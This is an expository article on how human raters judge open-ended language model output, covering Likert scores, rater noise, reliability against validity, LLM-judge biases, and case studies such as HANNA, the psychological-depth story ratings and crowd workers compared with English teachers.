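# Rating open-ended language model output with human judges: reliability, rater training and the limits of Likert scores

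## Why people rate open-ended text, and what a rating contains

Human evaluation of open-ended generation means asking people to judge text that a language model has written for a task with many acceptable results, such as a story, an essay, advice or conversation. A program can check a model's arithmetic against an answer key, but a short story has no such key, so researchers ask readers to score it, usually with a whole number from 1 to 5. Researchers use these scores to compare how well models write. They also use them to test software that scores text automatically, so errors in the human scores can affect later evaluations that rely on that software.

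### A task without an answer key

*Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, defines open-ended generation as writing new, coherent and fluent text from an existing text, such as a prompt. The prompt only loosely constrains the result. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories with human scores. One of its prompts describes an afterlife where the dead must fight every insect and animal they killed, and the newly dead person is an exterminator. The human-written story in the collection opens three thousand years into the fight, with raccoons and skunks attacking an unarmed man. Another writer might have the exterminator refuse to fight and apologise to the ants, one at a time, until they let him through. Both stories would answer the prompt with almost no phrases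 in common.

The older automatic measures score a text by the phrases it shares with a reference text. BLEU computes how many of the short word sequences in the new text also occur in the reference, and ROUGE computes how many of the reference's sequences occur in the new text. If either the human story or the apology story were the reference, the other would score close to zero, regardless of how good the stories are.

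HANNA also contains ten machine-written stories for the same prompt, and Chhun and colleagues print the openings of two of them. Both stories have a BLEU score of 0.01, compared with 1.00 for the human story measured against itself. Despite the equal BLEU scores, three raters gave the first machine story 2, 2 and 2 for relevance to the prompt and the second 5, 3 and 3. For coherence, the second machine story received 5, 2 and 4, the same ratings as the human story.

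Becker and colleagues trace the problem to datasets that supply a single reference, so that a valid text worded differently loses points. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, add that comparison with references becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. Automatic measures agree better with human ratings when scores are averaged over many texts. In HANNA, most of them had a rank correlation with human scores below 0.5 for single stories, but between 0.4 and 0.7 for system averages. People could use them to help sort the weak systems of 2022 from the stronger ones, but not to tell whether a given story was good.

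### The usual study

HANNA is a fairly typical example of how people collect ratings. Chhun and colleagues took 96 prompts and gathered eleven stories for each, one by a person and ten by different systems. Each story is an item, which in rating studies means the text or pair of texts that a rater judges (survey researchers use the same word for the question). Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored every story from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. This produced 19,008 scores. The researchers averaged the three workers' scores for each story, then averaged the stories for each system. Human stories averaged 3.76 across all criteria, compared with 2.73 for the best system (a version of GPT-2) and 1.86 for the worst.

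The systems are obsolete, but the format is still common. Of the papers Becker and colleagues counted, 22 used scores of this kind and ten asked raters to choose between two texts.

Researchers usually call such a score a "Likert score", which is a loose use of the name. The scale that the psychologist Rensis Likert proposed in 1932 is a set of statements about one attitude. Respondents mark how much they agree with each statement, and their answers are summed or averaged, so a mistake on one statement has little effect on the result. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 conference papers and found 37 that used Likert scales. Only one of the 37 combined the answers as Likert intended. The rest analysed each answer separately. In this literature, a Likert score now means a single answer on an ordered scale, so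 there are no other answers to reduce the effect of a mistake.

Researchers first used these scores to compare systems, and now also use them to check LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt with a task, a text and a criterion, and whose reply they treat as a score or a preference. It is far cheaper than a panel of readers, but Becker and colleagues list biases such as a preference for longer answers and a sensitivity to the order in which two texts appear. Researchers therefore compare its scores with human ones before relying on it. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) found that language models were better than the older automatic measures at comparing story-writing systems, but explained their scores poorly.

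By late 2026, a study may use human ratings only to check a language model's scores. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make generated stories rise and fall in suspense or humour as human ones do. They wanted readers to compare the methods directly, but expected so much disagreement that they could not collect enough ratings. Instead, ten native English speakers rated their response at successive points in a story, and the researchers checked a language model's scores against the average ratings before using the model to compare the methods. The check showed that when the model's scores for two points in a story differed by less than 10 on a 0 to 100 scale, human responses were hard to tell apart. For story coherence, the study relied on an LLM judge with HANNA's six criteria, which Chhun and colleagues had written for crowd workers.

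### The parts of a score

The three workers who read the human exterminator story gave it 1, 3 and 4 for complexity. They had the same text and the same question, so the spread must come from the workers. A simple way to think about it is to write each score as a sum:

score = quality of the text − severity of the rater + this rater's taste for this text + momentary error

Quality here means the average score the text would get from a very large number of suitable raters. Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than other raters, which is why it has a minus sign; a lenient rater has negative severity. Taste is a rater's lasting like or dislike of a particular text, apart from severity. For example, a rater who enjoys bleak endings might add a point for one. Momentary error covers anything that would change if the same rater scored the text again tomorrow, such as tiredness, a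 misread sentence or a slip of the mouse.

Suppose Ana, a lenient rater, and Ben, a strict one, score three stories for engagement. The parts in this table are hypothetical, since nobody can observe them directly.

| Rater | Story | Quality | Severity (subtract) | Taste | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 4.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ana | B | 3.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ana | C | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
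| Ben | A | 4.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben | B | 3.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | C | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 | 3 |

Ana puts story B first and Ben puts it last. Their averages are 4.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 3.0 for C, which is the right order. The averages for A and B also equal the stories' quality, but only because the two raters' severities and tastes happen to cancel, which would rarely happen with real raters. Story C comes out half a point too high because Ben's slip is averaged with only one other score.

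If the budget allows only one rater per story, and Ana rates C while Ben rates B, C gets a 3 and B gets a 2, although B is a full point better. Ben's greater severity cancels B's lead, and his dislike of the story puts its score below C's.

A researcher sees only the last column. The difference in severity is visible there, since Ana averages 4.0 and Ben 3.3, although this gap of about 0.7 understates the true gap of 1. But the researcher can't tell taste from error. Ben's 3 for story C could be a mild liking or a slip, and the researcher can find out only by asking him again.

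The same division appears in other fields. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), written for cancer specialists, summarises Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's version, which divides noise into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. An oncologist who consistently outlines larger treatment areas than a colleague is like a severe or lenient rater. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adds a term for items that anyone would find hard to label, such as ambiguous sentences. In the four-part sum, that difficulty is included in taste or error.

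Momentary error is real, but the evidence on its size comes from tasks that differ from story rating. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite work on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Scores in the middle of the scale moved more than those at the ends. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two model responses were, and rated some pairs again after a substantial delay. No second score differed from the first by more than one point. The two findings are compatible, because a move from 3 to 4 counts as a change in the first but is within the one-point limit found in the second. On a 1-to-5 scale, that move is still a quarter of the range.

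Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) measured several of these parts at once when they audited their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The raters' averages were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Setting aside the effect of the models, differences in raters' severity made up 29.1% of the variation in scores, and their differing reactions to particular sentences made up 22.9%. Another 32.6% combined raters' taste for individual outputs with momentary error. Differences between the models, which the benchmark was built to measure, accounted for 0.7% of the total variation. Dropping one rater changed the winning model in two of the three possible cases.

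This is probably close to the worst case. A handful of emojis gives a rater little to judge, and the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart, compared with nearly two points between the human stories and the weakest system in HANNA. But competing models today are often close in quality, and then even modest differences in raters' severity and taste can determine the ranking.

Taste also differs in kind from slips, which are mistakes, and severity, which is a habit. A reader who marks a story down for its bleak ending may be reporting their reaction honestly and accurately. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains conflicting verdicts on AI creative writing partly by differences between reader profiles. Taste is noise in a study meant to produce one ranking of systems, but it is needed to work out which readers a story would please.

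### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far ratings would stay the same with other raters or on another occasion. Ratings are reliable when differences in quality account for most of the differences between scores, and severity, taste and error account for little. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the emoji audit, alpha was 0.014. The raters who judged similarity were very consistent with themselves on a second viewing but still differed from one another, with alpha ranging from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form.

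Differences in rater severity reduce reliability for some purposes and hardly at all for others. If every rater scores every system, a strict rater lowers all the scores alike and the ranking stays the same. But a claim that a model "averages 4 out of 5" depends more on the panel, since stricter raters would have produced a different number. Correlation, a common way to compare raters, does not measure differences in severity. If you subtract a point from all of Ben's scores, his correlation with Ana stays the same. These differences can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the judges' severities spanned 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000, while every judge's correlation with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56.

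Validity is how far ratings measure the quality they are said to measure. The sum offers no protection here, because its first term is only whatever a large group of raters would agree on. Suppose two hurried raters score three stories for coherence, and both of them in fact respond to length:

| Story | Length in words | Contradictions in the plot | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 900 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
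| E | 500 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two hurried raters agree perfectly, so alpha is 1. A third hurried rater would give the same scores, and so would the first two if they rated the stories again next week. But if coherence means that a plot does not contradict itself, the raters have ranked the stories in reverse order, and hiring more raters of the same sort would only increase confidence in the wrong order.

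Sadab and Sakhawat found that the average number of emojis a model produced explained 78.7% of the differences between the models' average scores. When they compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the model in sixth place moved to first. However, the ratings were also unreliable, and length strongly influenced only one of the three raters. Elangovan and colleagues say that fluency can also sway ratings, because people tend to mistake text that is easy to read for text that is true. Yet they found that nine of 19 papers sampled from leading medical journals had used Likert scores to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

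Raters can also agree closely on a scale that does not work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer graded questions about hateful comments. Each step up the answer scale should require a more hateful comment. On the question about violence, the steps were out of order, although alpha among the models was 0.758.

Agreement between people can be even higher. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two LLM judges on 300 responses and found an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of its nine human raters. When human raters agree this closely, disagreement among them can't explain why an LLM judge's ratings differ from theirs. But no correlation among the raters can show whether they were rating the quality they had been asked about.

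## One story-rating study and its repeat with newer models

*Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which five students rated short stories on five criteria of psychological depth, a quality much harder to define than coherence. Their ratings reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, which is high for such a subjective task. In 2026 a second team, again including researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked seven students to rate stories by newer models on the same criteria, and alpha was 0.070, close to chance.

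### From 143 criteria to five

The 2024 scale draws on two theories of reading. Reader-response criticism deals with how a text affects its reader, and text world theory with how readers build a mental model of a story's world. Harel-Canada and colleagues searched academic databases, read 95 peer-reviewed articles and books, and listed 143 candidate criteria. They grouped these by theme and merged them into five: authenticity (does the story seem true to human experience?), empathy (does the reader feel with the characters?), engagement (does the story hold attention?), emotion provocation (does it stir strong feelings?) and narrative complexity (are the plot and characters intricate?). They wanted a list short enough to use, and don't claim it covers every psychological aspect of reading.

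The stories were based on 15 premises from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for stories and others write them. In one premise, a depressed person receives a service dog that is more depressed than its owner. For each premise, the researchers took three stories by Reddit users: one with many reader votes, one with a middling number and one with few. Five language models, including GPT-4, wrote another 450. Rating all 495 would have cost too much, so the researchers drew a balanced sample of 97, each about 450 words long.

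### Training, batches and pay

In November 2023 the researchers advertised to English and psychology students at UCLA. They wanted informed lay readers, somewhere between crowd workers and professional critics. They chose five of the 47 applicants based on their interests and their experience of analysing stories or psychology.

The five raters attended an introductory meeting, practised on an example and answered short questions meant to give them a common understanding of the criteria. The written part of the training, a "warm-up task", broke each criterion into questions. One question for engagement was whether the rater felt a need to keep reading. The instructions included the statements "There are no right or wrong answers" and "Your first impression is often the most valuable." Raters were also told not to rush or skip a criterion, and that they could give a middle score if unsure.

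Some of this advice probably reduced agreement between raters. A rater who follows it gives a 3 both to a moderately engaging story and to one they can't make up their mind about. Calibration is meant to get raters to use the scale the same way, but a rater who trusts first impressions may keep their own standards. The rating form did little to correct this, because it labeled only the ends of each scale, such as "Unengaging" and "Captivating", and raters had to decide for themselves what a 2, 3 or 4 meant.

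The training also made one of the criteria ambiguous. Harel-Canada and colleagues define emotion provocation as a story's power to stir the reader's emotions, and the rating form used that definition. But the warm-up questions were mostly about how well the writing depicts the characters' emotions. A story can describe grief skilfully and leave its reader unmoved, so two careful raters could have given it different scores because one judged the description and the other judged its effect on the reader.

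The students then worked alone at home and had seven days to finish. The researchers had felt tired when they rated stories themselves, so they divided the 97 stories into batches of 20 and encouraged, but did not require, breaks between batches. The work took 7.8 hours on average, or just under five minutes per story. Each student received $100, about $12.80 an hour.

In an exit survey, four of the five students reported fatigue and the fifth answered "maybe". Four said they would not have rated differently if rested, and one said maybe. These answers are weak evidence that fatigue did no harm, because tired raters may not notice that their standards have changed.

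All five students had the same tutorial, batch size and pay. No comparison group skipped the tutorial or read all the stories in one sitting, so the study can't show what any of these arrangements contributed to the result. It also can't separate their effects from the effect of choosing keen students from a much larger pool.

### Scores for GPT-4 and the Reddit writers

Alpha was similar for all five criteria, from 0.70 for engagement to 0.74 for empathy and narrative complexity. Harel-Canada and colleagues took this as support for the scale's validity, but agreement is evidence only of reliability.

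The average scores put GPT-4 level with or ahead of the most popular Reddit stories:

| Author | Authenticity | Empathy | Engagement | Emotion provocation | Narrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.89 | 3.68 | 3.94 | 3.53 | 3.80 |
| Reddit, many votes | 3.60 | 2.95 | 3.90 | 3.65 | 2.95 |
| Reddit, middling votes | 3.53 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| Reddit, few votes | 2.73 | 2.07 | 3.27 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
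| Llama-2-70B | 3.09 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 2.94 | 2.73 |

GPT-4's lead over the most popular stories was statistically significant only for empathy and narrative complexity. The students also guessed whether a person or a model had written each story. They were right about GPT-4's stories only 27% of the time, so prejudice against machine writing probably did little to lower GPT-4's scores.

However, the fractions in the published averages imply that the students read 18 stories by GPT-4 but only ten by humans, four of them from the most popular group. One of those four, about a man and his depressed dog, averaged 4.6 for empathy, so the other three must have averaged about 2.4 for the group to average 2.95. With so few stories, replacing one could noticeably change GPT-4's lead. Reddit posts are also fairly easy to beat. Harel-Canada and colleagues contrast their result with one by Chakrabarty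 and colleagues, who used longer stories by professional writers and found the human stories three to ten times as creative as the models'.

### Sixty pairs from closely matched models

The follow-up, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), tested whether reasoning models write better fiction. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and this training helps with mathematics and code. The researchers paired DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. They also paired GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, once with GPT-5 deciding how long to reason and once with its reasoning effort set to high. Each of the three matchups used the same 20 premises, which gave 60 pairs of stories.

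The recruitment closely followed the 2024 study. The researchers chose seven English and psychology students from 70 applicants, introduced them to the five criteria in online sessions, gave them seven days and paid them $100 each. This time the students compared two stories side by side instead of scoring single stories. Without knowing which model had written which, they chose one story for each criterion and one overall, with no ties allowed.

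| Matchup | Overall votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which an LLM judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4 to 77.5% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7 to 80.8% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27.4 to 57.5% | 19 of 20 |

All three intervals include 50%, so the votes don't establish an overall preference in any matchup. The results were a little clearer for single criteria. GPT-5 won 68.6% and 69.3% of votes for evoking empathy in its two matchups, and both intervals exclude 50%. DeepSeek-R1 won 61.4% of votes for emotion provocation but 39.3% for engagement.

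These figures come from the November version of the paper. The team posted an earlier version in September under a longer title, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? Depends on Who's Judging* (2026). The preference rates are the same in both versions, but the September intervals are much narrower, and both September intervals for GPT-5's overall lead exclude 50%. The wider November intervals are easier to believe. The researchers redrew the sample of readers many times by computer to see how far the results depended on these seven people, and only five of the 18 preference rates were clearly different from 50%. That matches the count from the November intervals, compared with 11 from the September ones.

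Agreement was very low in both versions. Two readers chose the same story 53.9% of the time on average (53.8% in September), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Alpha was highest for empathy, at 0.186, and lowest for narrative complexity, at 0.018.

### Taste or carelessness

Careless reading could produce figures like these. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes across all readers, but one reader's median was only 108 seconds, for two stories of about 500 words each and six questions. The researchers kept this reader, an English major and professional reader, partly because removing their votes hardly changed the overall result. That check can't detect carelessness, because if one of the seven readers had chosen at random, removing their votes would hardly change the result either. The same reader's preference for GPT-5 over GPT-4o in 16 of the 20 automatic-effort pairs is more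 reassuring, because guessing would rarely produce it.

Other readers also had consistent preferences. One chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of the 60 pairs, and another in 36.7%. Random choices would almost never produce 80% over that many pairs, so at least some of the disagreement came from stable differences in taste. The written comments give some idea of why readers disagreed. In one pair, a reader described story A as "like a prologue", and another thought it felt like the setup for a missing story. They had noticed much the same thing, but the first chose A because B's prose seemed nonsensical, and the second chose B because it was charming.

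The researchers also estimated how strongly each reader's choices on the five criteria predicted that reader's overall choice. Two readers gave relatively more weight to engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the criteria. For six of the seven readers, at least one criterion matched the overall choice far more often than chance would explain. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* treats these results as a sign of real differences in what readers value.

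Each reader's consistency may also reflect the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls judgments on separate criteria together. All six questions about a pair appeared on one form, so a reader who liked story A might have chosen it for most of them, even if that first impression came from a passing mood. But readers sometimes preferred different stories on different criteria. For the premise "Hide something from your reader until the very end", GPT-5 wrote a monologue whose speaker turns out to be a house, and GPT-4o wrote about a girl mourning her brother. All seven readers preferred GPT-4o's story for empathy, while five preferred GPT-5's for engagement.

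As further evidence that the readers were not careless, the researchers point out that all seven made the same overall choice in three of the 60 pairs. They take this to mean that readers agreed when the difference in quality was clear. But if each reader had tossed a coin, all seven would have had a 1 in 64 chance of matching on any given pair, so about one unanimous pair in the 60 would be expected. Three is more than that, but not by enough to prove much.

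### The judge that chose the reasoning model 59 times

The researchers also built an LLM judge. They tried several language models and prompts on the old stories and, for each criterion, kept the combination whose scores best matched the students' averages in the 2024 ratings. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.644 with the human scores. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers measured it on the same stories they had used to choose the combinations.

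The judge then scored the new stories from 1 to 5 on every criterion, and the story with the higher average won the pair. The reasoning model won 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), compared with 55.2% of the readers' votes. These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little because the first counts pairs and the second counts individual votes. If every pair had split 4 to 3 for the reasoning model, it would have received only 57% of the readers' votes while winning all 60 pairs. But the judge and the readers did disagree for DeepSeek, where the judge's overall choice matched the majority of readers in only 30% of pairs.

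Style accounts for some of this. The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost equal length, and the judge still chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. All five combinations of model and prompt gave results in the same direction, but three used the same language model, so the five results are not independent.

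The correlation of 0.644 on the 2024 stories therefore did not hold for the new ones. The 2024 set included stories from weak models that were easy to tell from GPT-4's, and a judge can get a good correlation by sorting those correctly. Judging by the readers' votes, the new pairs contained few such easy cases.

### How far agreement fell, and why

The drop from 0.72 to 0.070 may be smaller than it looks. The November version adds an analysis of the 2024 ratings using the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the stories, after removing differences in how severe the raters are. It fell from 0.24 in 2024 to 0.08 in 2026 for a single rater, and from 0.60 to about 0.27 for the average of five raters. That is still a large fall, but it starts from a much lower point than an alpha of 0.72 suggests.

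A single-rater figure of 0.24 is also hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.72. According to the software paper *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), alpha is itself a kind of intraclass correlation when differences between scores are squared. Harel-Canada and colleagues used a version for ordered categories, which weights differences somewhat differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The reason for it is unclear, so the 0.72 is best treated with caution.

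*The Reader is the Metric* gives intraclass correlations of 0.29 to 0.56 for the averaged ratings of the crowd workers in HANNA. With three workers per story, that corresponds to about 0.12 to 0.30 for a single worker, compared with 0.14 to 0.31 for a single student in the 2024 study, depending on the criterion. The comparison is rough because the stories and criteria were different, so it isn't a fair test of the tutorial or the careful recruitment. But there is no sign here that either made the students agree more than crowd workers did.

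The researchers mainly attribute the fall in agreement between 2024 and 2026 to the new stories being closer in quality. This is plausible, since taste counts for more when stories are similar in quality. In 2024, average scores for narrative complexity ranged from 2.43 for the worst model to 3.80 for GPT-4, and nobody would expect such a large gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. But the 2026 readers gave no scores, so no one measured the gap. The main human evidence that the stories were close in quality is that the readers' votes were split, which also happens when readers want different things from a story.

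The change of format could have lowered agreement too. On a five-point scale, a reader who sees no difference between two stories can give both a 3. A forced choice makes that reader pick one anyway, and two such readers will disagree half the time. The agreement statistic also counted a 3 and a 4 as a near miss in 2024, but in 2026 it counted every difference between two readers as a complete disagreement.

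The two versions of the paper explain the low agreement between readers differently. In the September version, the researchers say it may reflect close pairs, differing taste or noise, and that their quality checks reduce but don't eliminate the concern about careless rating. In the November version, they conclude that the disagreement is mostly genuine subjectivity. The September explanation fits the evidence better. The readers' steady leanings show that taste played a part, but no reader judged the same pair twice, so the remaining disagreements could be either taste or noise.

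The stories, the format and the readers all changed between the two studies, so comparing their results can't show how much each change mattered. The researchers could have learned more by having the seven students score some of the 97 old stories from 1 to 5. High agreement on those would have pointed to the new stories or the new format as the cause, and low agreement would have pointed to the readers or to the original figure. Having the students score some of the new stories in the same way would have helped separate the effect of the stories from that of the format. The researchers could also have estimated the noise by repeating a few pairs at the end of the week.

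## Choosing the raters

The UCLA researchers recruited students as a compromise between crowd workers, who are cheap and quick to hire, and professional critics, who are expensive and slow to hire. Most earlier researchers had used crowd workers. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested the quality of crowd workers' ratings and then gave the same task to English teachers. The model in their experiments, GPT-2, is long obsolete, but the problems they found with raters can arise with any model.

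### Crowd workers on three different days

Karpinska and colleagues first surveyed 45 conference papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate open-ended English text. The most common design was a five-point scale with three workers per item. Details about the raters were often missing: 32 papers didn't report their qualifications, 35 didn't report their pay, and 14 didn't report how many there were. Only 11 mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

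The researchers then ran the common design themselves. They took 200 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with a human-written story cut to at most 150 words. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Each experiment used the same stories but new workers, so any change in the scores had to come from the workers. The table gives average scores, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

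| Workers | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 4.05 (0.08) | 3.92 (0.02) | 3.66 (0.13) | 3.64 (0.02) |
| Over 90% of past work approved | 4.16 (0.07) | 4.07 (0.06) | 3.67 (0.07) | 3.68 (0.08) |
| Also 1,000 approved tasks | 3.91 (0.05) | 3.85 (0.08) | 3.60 (0.18) | 3.63 (0.07) |
| Also in an English-speaking country, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
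| Same requirements, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Same requirements, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Approved and experienced, other countries | 3.82 (0.03) | 3.45 (−0.01) | 3.25 (0.03) | 3.32 (−0.09) |

Approval rates and experience made little difference. Employers on the site rarely reject work, so an estimated 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more, and a 90% threshold excludes almost nobody. Restricting the task to English-speaking countries seemed to help on day 1, when alpha rose on all four criteria, but alpha fell back to around zero on day 2 under the same requirements. The restriction still looks worthwhile, because workers from other countries gave clearly lower coherence scores than workers from English-speaking countries did on any of the three days. Its effect on agreement is uncertain, because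 alpha varied as much between days with the same requirements as it did when the requirements changed.

Many Mechanical Turk workers can't have read the stories properly. The platform records the time between accepting a task and submitting it, which overstates the time spent by workers who accept several tasks at once. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between consecutive submissions. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story by Mechanical Turk's measure but had a median of 13 seconds by theirs. Removing workers with a median below 40 seconds discarded 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, it also raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter entry rules (99% approval and 10,000 approved tasks) helped little, since 35% of the ratings still came from workers below the 40-second limit.

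### The same stories beside better ones

The next group of workers rated only GPT-2 stories, which often wandered off the prompt within a few sentences. Their average ratings were close to those for human stories. For coherence, the average was 3.82, compared with 3.92 for the human stories on day 2. GPT-2 scored significantly lower than each day's human scores on at least one criterion, but the criteria varied: coherence and relevance against day 1, relevance and likability against day 2, and only coherence against day 3. A team that ran the study once would have seen only one of these results.

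Another group then rated both kinds of story, with the human and GPT-2 stories for each prompt shown side by side. The last two rows of this table show ratings from the teachers, who rated the two kinds separately.

| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, GPT-2 alone | 3.94 (0.11) | 3.82 (0.05) | 3.44 (0.10) | 3.42 (0.02) |
| Workers, GPT-2 beside human | 3.82 (0.10) | 3.39 (0.04) | 2.70 (0.06) | 2.99 (−0.04) |
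| Workers, human beside GPT-2 | 3.83 (0.13) | 3.83 (0.07) | 3.49 (0.20) | 3.48 (0.03) |
| Teachers, human | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |
| Teachers, GPT-2 | 4.56 (0.00) | 3.73 (0.17) | 2.54 (0.54) | 2.96 (−0.07) |

When workers saw human and GPT-2 stories side by side, a gap opened between the scores because GPT-2's fell, by 0.74 for relevance, while the human stories' scores did not rise. The workers' standard of comparison probably shifted. The scale labelled 1 "lowest" and 5 "highest" but gave them nothing to measure against. A worker who reads only muddled stories may give the least muddled one a 5, but rate it lower when it appears beside a human story for the same prompt.

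The severity term in the first section's sum is steady only while a rater's texts are of similar quality. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories became more lenient, which hid the difference in quality between those stories and the human ones. The grammar scores support this reading. GPT-2 wrote grammatically, and its grammar score stayed level with the human score even when workers saw the stories side by side, so they weren't simply marking down one of the two stories on every criterion.

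A score of 3.8 from a study that contains only machine text can't be compared with a 3.8 from another study. The side-by-side layout did not improve agreement among raters. Alpha for ratings of GPT-2's coherence was 0.05 before the change and 0.04 after.

### Three English teachers

The researchers found three qualified English teachers through personal contacts. The teachers rated the 200 human stories first and the 200 GPT-2 stories a week later, without being told that a machine had written any of them. They rated the human stories much higher on everything except grammar.

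Yet the teachers hardly agreed with one another. Apart from the 0.54 for the relevance of GPT-2's stories, their alphas ran from −0.07 to 0.25, not much better than the crowd's. Their average ratings could still separate the two sources because each average came from 600 ratings, enough for most individual disagreements to cancel out. For coherence, the gap between the averages was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.77. Alpha measures whether the teachers agreed about which stories from the same source were more coherent. The researchers calculated it separately for the human and GPT-2 stories, so the teachers' agreement that the human stories were better didn't count towards it. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people wrote better stories than GPT-2, but they don't reliably show how good any particular story is.

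Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert raters wherever possible, but their experiment does not establish that expertise explains the teachers' advantage over crowd workers. The same three teachers rated 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, while most crowd workers rated only one or two stories. In interviews, the teachers said that they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, that they had to readjust for GPT-2's stories, and that seeing both kinds together would have been easier. When crowd workers did see both kinds together, the gaps between their scores for human and GPT-2 stories were about two thirds the size of the teachers'. Some of the teachers' advantage may therefore have come from practice and comparison. Having a group of crowd workers rate 200 human stories first would have shown how much.

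The teachers seemed to read more carefully than the workers. Their average time per story rose from 69.8 seconds for human stories to 87.3 for GPT-2's, while the workers' average fell from 135.3 to 91.5. The workers' figures include pauses between tasks, so the direction of the change is more informative than the level. The teachers found relevance the easiest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories and coherence the hardest, because they kept trying to work out what nonsensical passages were meant to say.

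Two of the teachers later met to reconsider 60 cases of strong disagreement, 30 from each source. They first scored the stories again without seeing their old scores. Honest mistakes accounted for about 20% of the cases, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on whether this means that a teacher changed a score or that the two now agreed. Other disagreements arose because a teacher lacked background knowledge, or because the two differed on whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and they still differed on the rest because one was stricter than the other. Their agreement after discussion doesn't show how a third rater would have scored the stories, but the meeting did reveal rules that the instructions should have included.

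Three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, repeated the whole task. They also rated the human stories higher, giving them 4.55 for coherence compared with 3.99 for the model's stories, so the result didn't depend on using the researchers' acquaintances as raters.

The teachers did not cost much more. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk ($0.24 per rating), $187.50 from the first teachers ($0.31) and $262.50 on Upwork ($0.44). But if a researcher discards 42% of the Mechanical Turk ratings as too hasty, each remaining one costs $0.41.

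### Experienced assessors

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, recruited ten volunteers who were studying creative writing at honours or postgraduate level and had experience of marking it. The volunteers scored stories by twelve language models and five human writers, also creative writing students, out of ten on each of ten criteria. Each story described a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. GPT-4 averaged 80.2 out of 100 and the human writers 70.1, although the humans scored slightly higher for originality.

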